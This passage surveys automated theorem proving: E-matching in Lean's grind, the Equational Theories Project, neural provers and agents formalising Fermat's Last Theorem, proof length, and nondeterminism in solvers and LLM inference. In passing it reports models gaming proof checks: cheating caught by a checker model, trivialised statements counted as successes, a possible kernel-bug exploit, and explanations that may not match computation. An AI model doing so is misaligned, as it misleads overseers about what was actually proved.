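h₁        f a = b
h₂        c = g b  or  c = g b + 1
goal      a ≤ c
```

`grind` assumes c < a. It groups terms known to be equal, so f a and b go into the same group. Applying the same function to equal terms gives equal results, so `grind` also merges the groups containing those results.

To use the lemma, `grind` looks for terms of the form g (f x). The only application of g is g b, but b is in the same group as f a, so `grind` treats g b as g (f a) and sets x := a. The lemma then gives g (f a) = a, which puts a and g b in one group. This kind of matching, called E-matching, is simpler than unification in that only the lemma contains unknowns, but more powerful in that it takes into account all the equalities `grind` has recorded.

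`grind` now has to split h₂ into its two cases. It first tries c = g b, which gives c = a and contradicts c < a. It then backtracks, discarding the equalities that depended on this case, and tries c = g b + 1. This gives c = a + 1, and its solver for linear integer arithmetic finds that a + 1 < a is impossible. `grind` also has a solver for polynomial equations. If a contradiction does not depend on the current case, `grind` skips the remaining cases, just as a SAT solver jumps over irrelevant guesses.

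The earlier example with P a, P b and Q b shows how this differs from search with metavariables. To prove that some x satisfies both P and Q, `grind` assumes that no x does. Matching P x with the known facts gives two instances:

```
not (P a and Q a)
not (P b and Q b)
```

The second contradicts the facts P b and Q b. The instance for a is useless, but `grind` does not have to undo it, because instances of a general statement can all be true together. Isabelle and Aesop had to keep the choices ?x := a and ?x := b separate, because a metavariable can have only one value in a proof.

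Matching can also generate new terms without end. For example, matching the lemma `x < g x` on its right-hand side is safe, but a lemma that introduces `g (g x)` whenever `g x` appears creates a new term that matches again. `grind` therefore limits the number of rounds. It also depends on library authors to mark useful lemmas and the form of term that should trigger them. It is a poor choice for puzzles with thousands of case splits, for which The Lean Language Reference recommends `bv_decide`.

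### Twenty-two million implications

In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) tested what automatic provers can contribute to a large mathematical study. They considered sets with a single operation ◇ and no further assumptions about it, and listed the 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. For every ordered pair of different laws, they asked whether the first implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

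Some answers are easy. The law x = y ◇ z implies that the set has only one element, since any two elements would both equal the same product. The commutative law, on the other hand, does not imply the associative law, as a two-element table shows:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so the operation is commutative. It is not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 is 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) is 1.

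The project began in September 2024 and answered the last question in April 2025. It found that 8,178,279 implications (37 per cent) are true and 13,855,357 are false, counting the trivial cases in which a law implies itself. Lean checked every result, so participants could combine work by strangers and by many different programs without anyone refereeing millions of proofs.

The true implications suited automatic provers. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third, and reversing all the products in a true implication gives another true implication. Only 10,657 true implications therefore needed their own proof. Automatic provers proved enough implications to generate all the rest, and did so extremely fast. People formalised only a very small number by hand. Some of the proofs are hard for people to find. One law with four operations, x = (y ◇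 x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), implies that the underlying set has only one element. Every known proof of this came from a computer, although the participants rewrote one so that people could follow it.

Refuting the false implications required more varied methods. Programs refuted many by testing small tables by brute force, but this soon becomes impractical because there are 16 tables for two elements, 19,683 for three and more than four billion for four. Programs also tried formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by with different coefficients. Some counterexamples have to be infinite, because more than 800 of the false implications hold in every finite set. For many of these harder cases, the participants built the operation step by step, choosing each new product so that it would not violate the law.

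General methods failed to refute perhaps two dozen false implications, which needed constructions of their own. The hardest took several months to refute, and the proof is just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Automatic provers still helped, because they could show which simplifying assumptions left a counterexample possible. One implication and its mirror image were still open for finite sets when the paper appeared in December 2025.

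*Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), which studies laws for associative operations, reuses the project's program for converting Vampire's proofs into Lean.

Language models contributed little to the main result. Terence Tao, a co-author of the paper, wrote on his blog in December 2025 that modern AI tools could have settled many of the implications, but that automatic provers, which he called "good old-fashioned AI", already handled most of those at far lower cost. He added that the participants had done most of the work in 2024, before more advanced models became available.

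## 2016–2026: Neural provers and the symbolic systems they run on

A neural prover is a system in which a trained neural network proposes proofs or proof steps. Between 2016 and 2026, these networks went from ranking facts to planning and writing whole proofs, while proof assistants continued to carry out and check every step. Language models did little for the Equational Theories Project in 2024, but in 2026 the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote a research-level Lean development about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations for fluids. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses that development as a reference point for mathematical proofs.

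### Ranking facts

Researchers first used neural networks to select relevant facts for automatic provers, as Sledgehammer's MaSh filter does. In 2016 Geoffrey Irving, Christian Szegedy and colleagues trained neural networks to pick facts from the Mizar proof assistant's library for the prover E.

Isabellm, a neural prover for Isabelle that runs on a laptop, contains a recent version of such a ranking. As Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, explains, a network can turn the goal and every lemma into lists of numbers, called vectors. The program then calculates how closely the goal's vector g and a lemma's vector p agree in direction:

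```
similarity = (g · p) / (|g| |p|)
```

If g is (1, 2), a lemma at (2, 4) scores 1 because it points the same way, and a lemma at (2, −1) scores 0 because it is at right angles. In practice, the vectors have hundreds of entries. The training data come from earlier proofs. For each goal, a lemma that a successful proof used should score higher than lemmas the program retrieved but did not need.

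In a system that uses a neural network only to choose which facts the automatic prover receives, the prover does all the searching and the proof assistant checks the result.

### Proposing tactics in a search tree

In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave a language model the next choice, the proof step itself. Their system, GPT-f, worked with Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step substitutes terms into a known statement. Stoskopf (2026), in *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, describes the search. The network read a goal and wrote several candidate steps, each with a probability, and Metamath rejected those that did not fit. An ordinary program kept the open goals in a queue and always continued with the goal whose steps had the highest combined probability:

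```
goal
├─ step A  0.6       leaves goal 1    0.6     first
│  └─ step C  0.4    leaves goal 3    0.24    third
└─ step B  0.3       leaves goal 2    0.3     second
```

Aesop uses the same arithmetic, but a user estimates the percentage for each rule once, whereas GPT-f's network estimated percentages anew for each goal. General pretraining, before the network saw any formal proofs, raised GPT-f's success rate by 11 percentage points.

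A proof step often leaves several goals, and the proof needs all of them. HyperTree Proof Search, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Meta published in 2022, scores a step by multiplying a neural network's estimates of the chance of proving each goal it leaves. A step that leaves two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.45, so the program ranks it below a step that leaves one goal with a chance of 0.6. As the search tree grows, the program revises the estimates for goals higher up.

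Isabellm uses a simpler search. The language model receives the goal, the steps so far and possibly useful facts, then generates three to eight short commands. Isabelle runs each one. From the commands that work, the program keeps a fixed number of the resulting states, preferring those with the fewest open subgoals, and permanently discards the rest. If the number of subgoals stops falling, the program samples more varied commands from the model and adds standard attempts of its own, such as induction on a variable. Hou also tried a more elaborate tree search but found it much slower. Isabellm proved some lemmas on which Sledgehammer had failed, though it can also call Sledgehammer.

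Tactics are hard to search over because their arguments can be arbitrarily long. Lean's `use`, for example, accepts any expression as the value for a "there exists". *Nazrin* (2026) therefore restricts the network to small tactics with finitely many possible arguments, chosen so that together they can still build every Lean proof. Once a metavariable has a value, only backtracking can change it, as in Isabelle's search for an x with P x and Q x.

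### Reinforcement learning and AlphaProof

People have written only a few million lines of formal proofs, which is little training material for a language model. But a proof assistant can check whether a new proof is correct, so a neural prover can produce its own examples. It attempts many statements, trains on the proofs that the kernel accepts, and tries again. Goedel-Prover (2025) generated 1.64 million formal statements and trained on proofs of more than 800,000 of them. The kernel cannot filter out bad statements, so if a translation from ordinary mathematics makes a statement trivial, a worthless proof of it still counts as a success.

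AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combined this kind of training with a tree search taken from the company's game-playing programs. The network proposed tactics and estimated how promising each position was, the search decided which position to explore next, and Lean ran the tactics and checked the proof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took up to three days per problem.

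A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points within the contest's time limit. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language without using a proof assistant, so human graders had to check them.

*NanoProof* (2026) presents an open system that also learns by proposing tactics and searching. Its search leaves unnecessary steps in its proofs, so the program deletes tactics one at a time and reruns the rest. In a representative training run, this shortened 59 per cent of the proofs that had more than one tactic. The developers also found that the program connecting their search to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. They now export every proof as a separate Lean file and check it again.

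### Whole proofs and error messages

A network that proposes one tactic at a time has to run again after every step. Alternatively, a network can write a complete proof, compile it in Lean, and use the error messages to revise it. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a simple version of this method. A language model writes the Lean file, Lean checks it for errors, and once it compiles, another model checks it for cheating. The paper attributes most of the success of such systems to the choice of model, repeated revision, a record of earlier attempts and the ability to search.

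The network generates the whole text, Lean checks it, and the search consists of successive drafts, with no explicit search tree. Lean's messages make this more than blind repetition because they distinguish a syntax error from an unknown name, a type mismatch, a failed tactic or a timeout. But unlike a backtracking program, the model isn't forced to keep track of dead ends. Stoskopf lists agents that alternate between two versions of a file or retry a strategy that has already failed.

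ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) combined many parallel attempts with long series of revisions. It solved 580 of 660 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and its longest successful run took about 53 hours.

### General-purpose agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Seed-Prover is a specialised system, but by 2026 general-purpose language models could do similar work as agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly uses tools, in this case to edit files, search a library and run a proof assistant. Stoskopf reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Rocq. It divided the work among 141 subagents and made 12,427 tool calls.

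The largest example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents formalise a simplified version of it in Lean, which took 11 days. The agents ran on an internal general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

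The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each theorem statement to those it depends on, which they used to decide what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, adds that agents without this shared record duplicated each other's work. The graph serves the same purpose as the Logic Theorist's list of open subproblems, but has about 30,000 entries.

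According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the theorem's one-line statement and sometimes commented on priorities. Before agents tried to prove a new statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

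The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the library it builds on. The networks chose the definitions, the intermediate theorems and the tactics. The agents did part of the search, using the graph as memory, and Lean's tactics did the rest. Lean and the independent checker Nanoda both checked the result. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community project to formalise the same theorem, also compiled and checked the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had already put the odds that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9 per cent, so for him the formal version changes nothing about the mathematics.

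Language models have also formalised new results. The mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem of Paul Erdős that carried a $1,000 prize. According to de Moura, they used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra's development about fluids covers blow-up results, in which a solution of the equations becomes infinite in finite time.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) concluded in September that nobody needs to write Lean by hand any more, and noted that the Fermat formalisation had "hardly caused a stir".

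### One proposed line inside Lean

Suppose that a, b and c are integers and a language model has to prove

```
(a + b) * c = c * (a + b)
```

The model writes `apply mul_comm`. To Lean this is only text. After reading it as a call to the tactic `apply`, Lean looks up the name `mul_comm` and finds a lemma about any type with a commutative multiplication. The model has supplied neither the type nor the two factors, so Lean puts in metavariables:

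```
elaboration    ?x * ?y = ?y * ?x,  for a type ?G with a commutative multiplication ?m
unification    ?G := ℤ,  ?x := a + b,  ?y := c
type classes   ?m := multiplication of integers
proof term     mul_comm (a + b) c
```

After the model writes two words, Lean's symbolic procedures work out the rest. The unifier matches the lemma with the goal. To confirm that both contain the same multiplication, Lean needs a value for ?m, which it finds with the Prolog-like search through its list of instances. The kernel then checks the proof term.

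Each of these procedures can also reject the line. If the model writes `mult_comm`, Lean reports an unknown name. If the right-hand side of the goal is c * a + c * b, unification fails, because c * (a + b) does not turn into that expression by computation alone. The model can respond by trying `ring`, which applies the laws of algebra and closes the goal. If a, b and c are 2 × 2 matrices, the expressions match, but the search for instances finds no commutative multiplication for them, and the goal is false for some matrices.

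Lean processes a line of proof the same way whether a person, a small network in a tree search or an agent wrote it. A model can therefore start a backtracking search by writing one word, `aesop` or `grind`.

### How much machine-written proofs use tactics

OpenAI's published machine-written Lean proofs rely on such searches more than Mathlib does. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared the proof terms of 96 of OpenAI's projects with those in Mathlib. OpenAI's terms were longer, mostly because the proofs called more automation, which tends to produce long terms. The two collections cover different subjects, so some of the difference may come from the mathematics.

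Counting tactics only in finished proofs leaves out the failed attempts. *Eureka* (2026), which describes an agent that proves Lean statements for the public, examined both for 1,896 solved problems. The arithmetic tactics `norm_num`, `ring` and `nlinarith` had a share in accepted proofs 0.6 to 0.7 times their share in the attempts. Tactics that organise a proof were more common in accepted proofs. The share of `obtain`, which unpacks a "there exists" or an "and", was 1.5 times as large there as in the attempts. The agent seems to use arithmetic tactics as quick guesses, many of which fail. Tactic use also varied by subject, and proofs about programs used `cases` about 16 times as often as mathematical proofs did.

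Tactics can also solve some problems without a model. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) tested a tool that tries a list of Rocq's automatic tactics. It proved 52 of 244 competition problems (21 per cent), including 35 per cent of the easy problems but only 6 and 3 per cent of the two harder groups. On those 52 problems, agents with an improved toolset that included this tool needed 3 cents and 11 seconds on average, compared with 6 cents and 19 seconds for agents with an older toolset. *SorryDB* (2026) ran individual tactics on gaps in real Lean projects. The tactics that filled the most gaps were `grind`, `aesop` and `exact?`, which looks for a single library lemma that closes the goal. `exact?` did best in teaching material, where one lemma is often enough, while `grind` succeeded across a wider range of projects.

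Fan and DeDeo (2026), in *Ablation and the Meno*, developed a way to withhold tactics from an agent within Lean itself. They sorted Lean's tactics into five levels of strength, from `apply` at the bottom through `simp` to `grind` and specialised tactics at the top. In their experiment, however, they instead withheld the tactics that can introduce the axiom of choice, about 14 per cent of the total. Claude still proved all three test theorems many times, including the completeness of the real numbers, but it could still use `simp`, `ring` and `omega`. Withholding tactics by strength would better test how much an agent depends on automation.

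Networks can also work inside a tactic such as `grind`, which has to decide which instances of a lemma to create and which cases to split. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, found that replacing the tactic's rules for these choices with learned ones broke about as many proofs as it gained. They then ran the learned version only after the ordinary one had failed, so no existing proof could be lost. An addition that tries out case splits before committing to one proved five theorems on which `grind` had run out of time. Predicting the right split from the form of the goal worked no better than chance.

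### De Moura's argument for strong tactics

De Moura argues in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* that proof assistants still need strong tactics, even if models can write thousands of lines by themselves. He compares proving to a game in which every tactic is a possible move. With only basic moves, such as applying a lemma or unfolding a definition, a routine argument can take hundreds of steps, while a strong tactic can do the same work in one. Having a language model write out all the steps is like having it do long arithmetic without a calculator. It may succeed, but it needs much more computation, and it would be better used to choose lemmas and plan the proof.

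Stoskopf calculates that a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps in a row without an error only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If a single tactic replaces those 50 steps, the model has only one step to get right. The tactic's advantage is smaller in practice, because the proof assistant reports errors and the model can correct them.

De Moura adds that short proofs are better training data, so good automation now leads to better models later. He also wants tactics that a model can run step by step and steer, because success or failure alone gives the model little information. As evidence, he mentions that AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover all use Lean. This is weak support for the value of strong tactics, because Lean's large library and active community could also explain its use. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, which is another reason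 to look for evidence from elsewhere.

### One textbook in two proof assistants

Josef Urban's experiment with Chad Brown's proof assistant Megalodon looks like a counterexample. Megalodon has a basic library of set theory and numbers and little automation. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes using ChatGPT 5.2 to formalise James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in Megalodon. A script repeated the same short prompt whenever the model stopped working. Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, the model wrote about 130,000 lines, for about $100 in subscription fees. Megalodon has a tool that sends goals to automatic provers, but the tool cannot select relevant facts or turn the answers into Megalodon proofs, and Urban did not find it very useful.

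Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026), in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, repeated the experiment with Isabelle. ChatGPT 5.2 did the first half and Claude Opus 4.6 the second, in 24 active days. The Isabelle column gives the length of each proof alone, followed in brackets by the length of the whole textbook section with its definitions and supporting lemmas:

| | Megalodon | Isabelle |
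|---|---|---|
| Total lines | about 130,000 | 85,472 |
| Unproved gaps | many | none |
| Urysohn lemma | 2,964 | 287 (3,126) |
| Urysohn metrization theorem | 2,174 | 1,196 (3,373) |
| Tietze extension theorem | 10,369 | 324 (3,597) |

The individual proofs look far shorter in Isabelle because the agents there had moved most of the work into supporting lemmas. The largest difference, for the Tietze theorem, has a second cause. Munkres's proof adds up infinitely many functions and relies on facts about limits that his book covers only eight sections later. The agent did not have these facts, so it wrote out 12 terms of the sum, which produced about 6,000 useless lines. It then gave up this approach and proved the missing facts. A library that already contained them would have helped more than a better tactic.

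The completeness of the Isabelle version is better evidence for de Moura's view. Bryant and colleagues credit that completeness largely to Sledgehammer, which selects facts and rebuilds proofs. But the two projects differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of tactics. Isabelle's larger library supplied much of the analysis, the second half used a different model, and Megalodon's total includes exercises.

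Strong tactics also caused trouble. The models often ended a step with `auto`, which could search for minutes without result when thousands of simplification rules were loaded. People corrected the model most often because of runaway tactics. The researchers finally stopped letting it choose tactics while writing a proof. It had to write the outline first and mark every step with `sorry`, Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof. Sledgehammer then worked on all the gaps at once, with ten seconds for each, and the fastest proofs went into the file. Where Sledgehammer failed, the model split the step into smaller ones.

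The finished text contains 8,879 calls to `blast`, 4,608 to `simp` and only 576 to `auto`. Sledgehammer does not appear in the count because it leaves behind only the tactic it suggested. Bryant and colleagues conclude that having the model handle structure and automatic provers handle single steps seems to work better than leaving both to the model. This supports de Moura's view of what work a model should do. The repeated timeouts that `blast` and `auto` caused when the model called them freely also support his demand for control.

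Isabelle accepted all 806 results, but a review found weak definitions. The model's definition of a topology on a set X does not require open sets to be subsets of X, so {1} can be an open set in the space {0}. The theorems remain correct because each one states the assumptions it needs, but the definition could mislead someone who reuses it.

*Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes four agents that competed for rewards while formalising the book's chapters on algebraic topology in Megalodon, without using its automatic provers. They produced about 39,000 lines a day, compared with 7,000 for a single agent. Agents evidently don't need strong tactics to produce formal mathematics in bulk, but the number of lines is a poor measure of progress because some of them repeat the same calculation 12 times.

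### Correct but needlessly long

Proofs can be long even when the prover has strong tactics. In *AI and Isabelle*, Paulson found that Claude has learned Isabelle's conventions and writes readable, well-structured proofs, but breaks them into needlessly small steps. Some of the proofs are thousands of lines long, often with duplicated or symmetrical arguments.

One of Paulson's examples is Feuerbach's theorem, which says that certain circles associated with any triangle touch each other. Claude translated a proof from HOL Light, a relative of HOL, and the proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500. Paulson blames verbose and unnecessary calculations. The original also used tactics for arguments "without loss of generality". Its first lemma, about two touching circles, assumes that the first radius is no larger than the second, since swapping the circles changes nothing. A proof without this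 step has to cover both cases.

Paulson reduced the translation to 900 lines, partly by automatic means. It was still four times as long as the original, so Isabelle's tools did not remove all the excess. He recommends Sledgehammer for repairing and simplifying machine-written proofs. Given a claim and the relevant facts, it may find a single line that replaces a long calculation.

Overlong proofs also occur with models other than Claude and in proof assistants other than Isabelle. Aryal found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's Lean proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. Kaliszyk reports that machine-written proofs in Mizar were twice as long as the human ones. The tool ProofOptimizer (2025) cut one generated proof of a Putnam problem from 1,097 tokens to 76.

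These results qualify de Moura's argument. A model may have a strong tactic available and still write a longer proof, and a kernel accepts either one. Training that rewards any accepted proof does not favor shorter ones unless the developers shorten the proofs first, as in NanoProof. A strong tactic can therefore help both while the model searches for a proof and later, when someone cleans up the result.

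Whether the length matters depends on what the proof is for. Paulson rejects the idea of treating machine-written proofs like compiler output, which people run without reading. He argues that mathematical texts contain gaps and errors that a translation can carry over, and that a model might exploit a bug in the kernel. He also thinks people should be able to read formal proofs. Avigad (2026) makes a related point in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, using a theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers had spent almost two years preparing its formalisation when the company Math Inc. completed it with an AI agent. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so Avigad considers the formal proof close to worthless on its own. The volunteers wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library for later work, and they still had to revise the agent's code before it could serve that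 purpose.

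## What is deterministic in symbolic provers, and how neural networks differ

A language model that receives the same theorem twice may write two different proofs, while a tactic such as `blast` normally finds the same proof every time. But engineers can now make a language model repeat its output exactly, and computer scientists have called backtracking search "nondeterministic" since the 1960s, so determinism alone does not distinguish symbolic AI from neural networks.

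### Floyd's `choice`

In 1967 Robert Floyd proposed writing search programs as if the computer could guess. As Apt and Olderog (2022) explain in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, he added an instruction `choice(t)`, which returns some whole number from 1 to t, and labelled every end point of a program as a success or a failure. Only runs that end in success count. Here is his program for the queens puzzle, reduced to a 4 × 4 board:

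```
for col := 1 to 4
    row := choice(4)
    if another queen attacks (row, col) then fail
    put a queen on (row, col)
```

The program has no instructions for backtracking. The reader is meant to assume that `choice` always picks a row that leads to a solution, if there is one. If `choice` instead drew rows at random, the program would succeed only about twice in 256 runs, since two of the 256 possible arrangements are solutions.

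No computer can guess like this, so Floyd gave rules for mechanically translating such a program into an ordinary one. HOPL's *FORTRAN-based non-deterministic language*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, reprints a 1974 explanation of these rules. The translated program saves the old value of a variable before changing it. `choice(4)` first returns 4. At `fail`, the program runs backwards and restores the saved values until it reaches the latest choice, where it tries the next lower number. When no number is left, it continues back to the choice before that:

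```
4, 2          no safe row in column 3: go back
4, 1, 3       no safe row in column 4: go back
3, 1, 4, 2    solution
```

The earlier search of the same board counted up from 1 and found 2, 4, 1, 3, which is the mirror image. Floyd's program allows both solutions, but the translation finds the same one on every run.

Nondeterministic rules permit several choices, and a deterministic program tries those choices in a fixed order. The rules of a logic are nondeterministic in Floyd's sense because several may fit the same goal. Prolog fixes the order by starting with the first clause and the leftmost condition. Paulson notes that Isabelle's unifier returns its answers in a fixed order even when there are infinitely many.

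### Why the same order gives the same proof

The next step of a backtracking prover depends only on the open goals, the values of the metavariables and the alternatives it has stored. Two runs that start in the same state, with the same rules in the same order, therefore take the same steps. Best-first search is also deterministic if the program has a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the older goal.

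The order of the facts is part of the input. In the example with P a, P b and Q b, Isabelle tried a first and had to backtrack. If P b came first in the list, Isabelle would find b immediately.

The speed of the computer can also affect the result. Sledgehammer normally gives `metis` one second to rebuild a proof, so a call that succeeds in 0.7 seconds on one computer fails on a computer half as fast, where it would need 1.4 seconds. Lean avoids this by counting heartbeats instead of seconds. A heartbeat is a thousand small memory allocations, and the default limit is 200,000 heartbeats per command. A slow computer takes longer to reach the limit but reaches it at the same point in the search. According to Lean's documentation, when Lean reuses the result of an earlier step, it can also restore the heartbeat count, so the following steps have the same budget as before.

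When several provers run at once, the result can depend on which finishes first. For example, when agents formalised Munkres's *Topology* in Isabelle, the fastest proof of each step went into the file. If one prover needs 4.0 seconds and another 4.1, a background task can change which finishes first, and the user gets a different line. Timing no longer matters after that, because the file keeps the chosen line.

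Some solvers also use random numbers to make choices. They calculate these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same run. Changing the seed can turn success into failure. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) identified 103 formulas from one project on which the SMT solver Z3 was unreliable. For four of these, the unreliability appeared only when they changed the seed.

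### Reproducible but not robust

A result is reproducible if the same input produces it again. It is robust if it also stays the same when the input changes in ways that make no logical difference. The search for x = w is reproducible but not robust, because swapping two assumptions can make it run forever.

Zhou and colleagues measured how common such failures are in program verification. Tools such as Dafny and F* translate each claim about a program into a formula, called a query. An SMT solver then tries to show that the claim's negation is impossible. Zhou and colleagues collected 17,043 queries from six finished projects. For each query, they made 60 variants by shuffling the assumptions, 60 by consistently renaming symbols and 60 by changing the random seed, then ran the solver Z3 on each variant for up to a minute. They called a query stable if Z3 solved at least 95 per cent of its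 variants and unsolvable if it solved fewer than 5 per cent. They called it unstable if the rate lay in between or the three kinds of change led to different verdicts.

With the newest Z3, 2.6 per cent of the queries were unstable. The share reached 5.0 per cent, or 103 queries, in the Dafny version of Komodo, a program that isolates other programs from each other. Shuffling alone exposed 38 of these and renaming alone exposed seven. Dafny and F* had traditionally tested stability by changing the seed, which catches only a fraction of unstable queries.

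Instability in a few per cent of queries is enough to disrupt a large project. One storage system had 175 unstable queries out of 5,600, and any edit could break one of them, perhaps in code the programmer had never seen. The true rate during development is probably higher, since programmers usually repair the worst cases before they publish. When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds, the share of unstable queries stayed about the same.

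Updating Z3 from one release to another also made 285 stable queries unstable. Zhou and colleagues tested the versions in between and found that two of 1,453 changes to the source code accounted for 192 of these queries. Each change affected at most 21 lines, and both affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement. Z3's developers had independently traced a similar problem to the same two changes and fixed it.

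SMT solvers are still sensitive to the order of their input. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran 60,000 reordered variants of queries on Z3 and cvc5. Z3 was unstable on 8 per cent of randomly chosen queries from model checking, a method that looks for reachable error states in a program. It was unstable on 29 per cent of hard queries, which had timed out on at least one of the solvers. Some queries took almost sixteen minutes in their original order and hardly any time in another.

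Programmers can reduce instability. Zhou and colleagues found almost none in vWasm, a compiler whose developers had switched off Z3's non-linear arithmetic, limited the unfolding of recursive functions and chosen by hand when Z3 should use each "for all" fact. In two more recent projects covered by *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025), between 0 and 1.43 per cent of queries were unstable, depending on the version. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to put every query into a standard order with standard names before passing it to the solver.

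Proof assistants have the same weakness whenever they rerun a tactic that searches. Rocq users have long complained about unpredictable heuristics. A finished proof term is safer because checking it requires no search.

### Where a language model's variation comes from

A language model's next token usually comes from a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors tokens to which the network gives high scores, since the probability of a token is proportional to e^(score/T). Suppose `ring` has a score of 2, `simp` has a score of 1, and there are no other candidates:

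| Temperature | `ring` | `simp` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same text. In practice it often does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the sum. With three digits, for example:

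```
(1000 + 4) + 4   →   1000 + 4   →   1000
1000 + (4 + 4)   →   1000 + 8   →   1010
```

Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server processes together, because programs on graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums differently for small and large batches. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service. People had commonly attributed the variation to the GPU's many cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

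The server is deterministic, in that the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but a single user supplies only some of those requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in their scores can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that in the lab's test of Qwen3-235B, a thousand identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first diverged around token 103.

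### Making a language model repeat itself

The solution is to split every sum the same way, whatever the batch size. With this change, all thousand texts were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a throughput penalty of about 61.5 per cent for the lab's first version and about 34 per cent after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, improved it.

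Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. The server had to use the slower method for all of them, and total throughput fell by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast GPU programs but controls the size of the batches they receive. It produced 15 to 324 per cent more text in the same time than the method that splits every sum the same way.

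Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, under such variations. On the model Gemma3-4B, each of the four configurations sometimes produced different scores for the same text. They then built their own server and proved it deterministic with the program verifier Verus and the solver Z3, under stated assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

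Their definition requires the same model, configuration, prompt and random seed. A model can therefore be deterministic at any temperature if the server fixes the seed. Qin and colleagues add that a server whose scores are always zero would also be deterministic.

### Rules, traces, unfamiliar problems and cost

Symbolic provers and neural networks can both be deterministic, but they differ in how easily people can inspect and change them. People wrote a symbolic prover's rules, so they can read a rule, prove it sound and change it without editing the others. This let Zhou and colleagues trace 115 unstable queries to a ten-line change. Nobody can search a network's weights this way, because no single weight contains the advice to try `ring` on an algebraic identity. Training that corrects one behavior may also affect many others.

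A symbolic prover can also record each step it tried and why it gave up, but not all of them do. Kappelmann distinguishes "white-box" tools, whose search users can predict and examine, from "black-box" tools. This distinction does not match the one between symbolic and neural systems. He counts hammers as black boxes alongside provers based on machine learning, and even Isabelle's `auto` does not fully qualify as a white box. A language model can generate an explanation of why it chose a lemma, but that text may not match the calculation that led to the choice.

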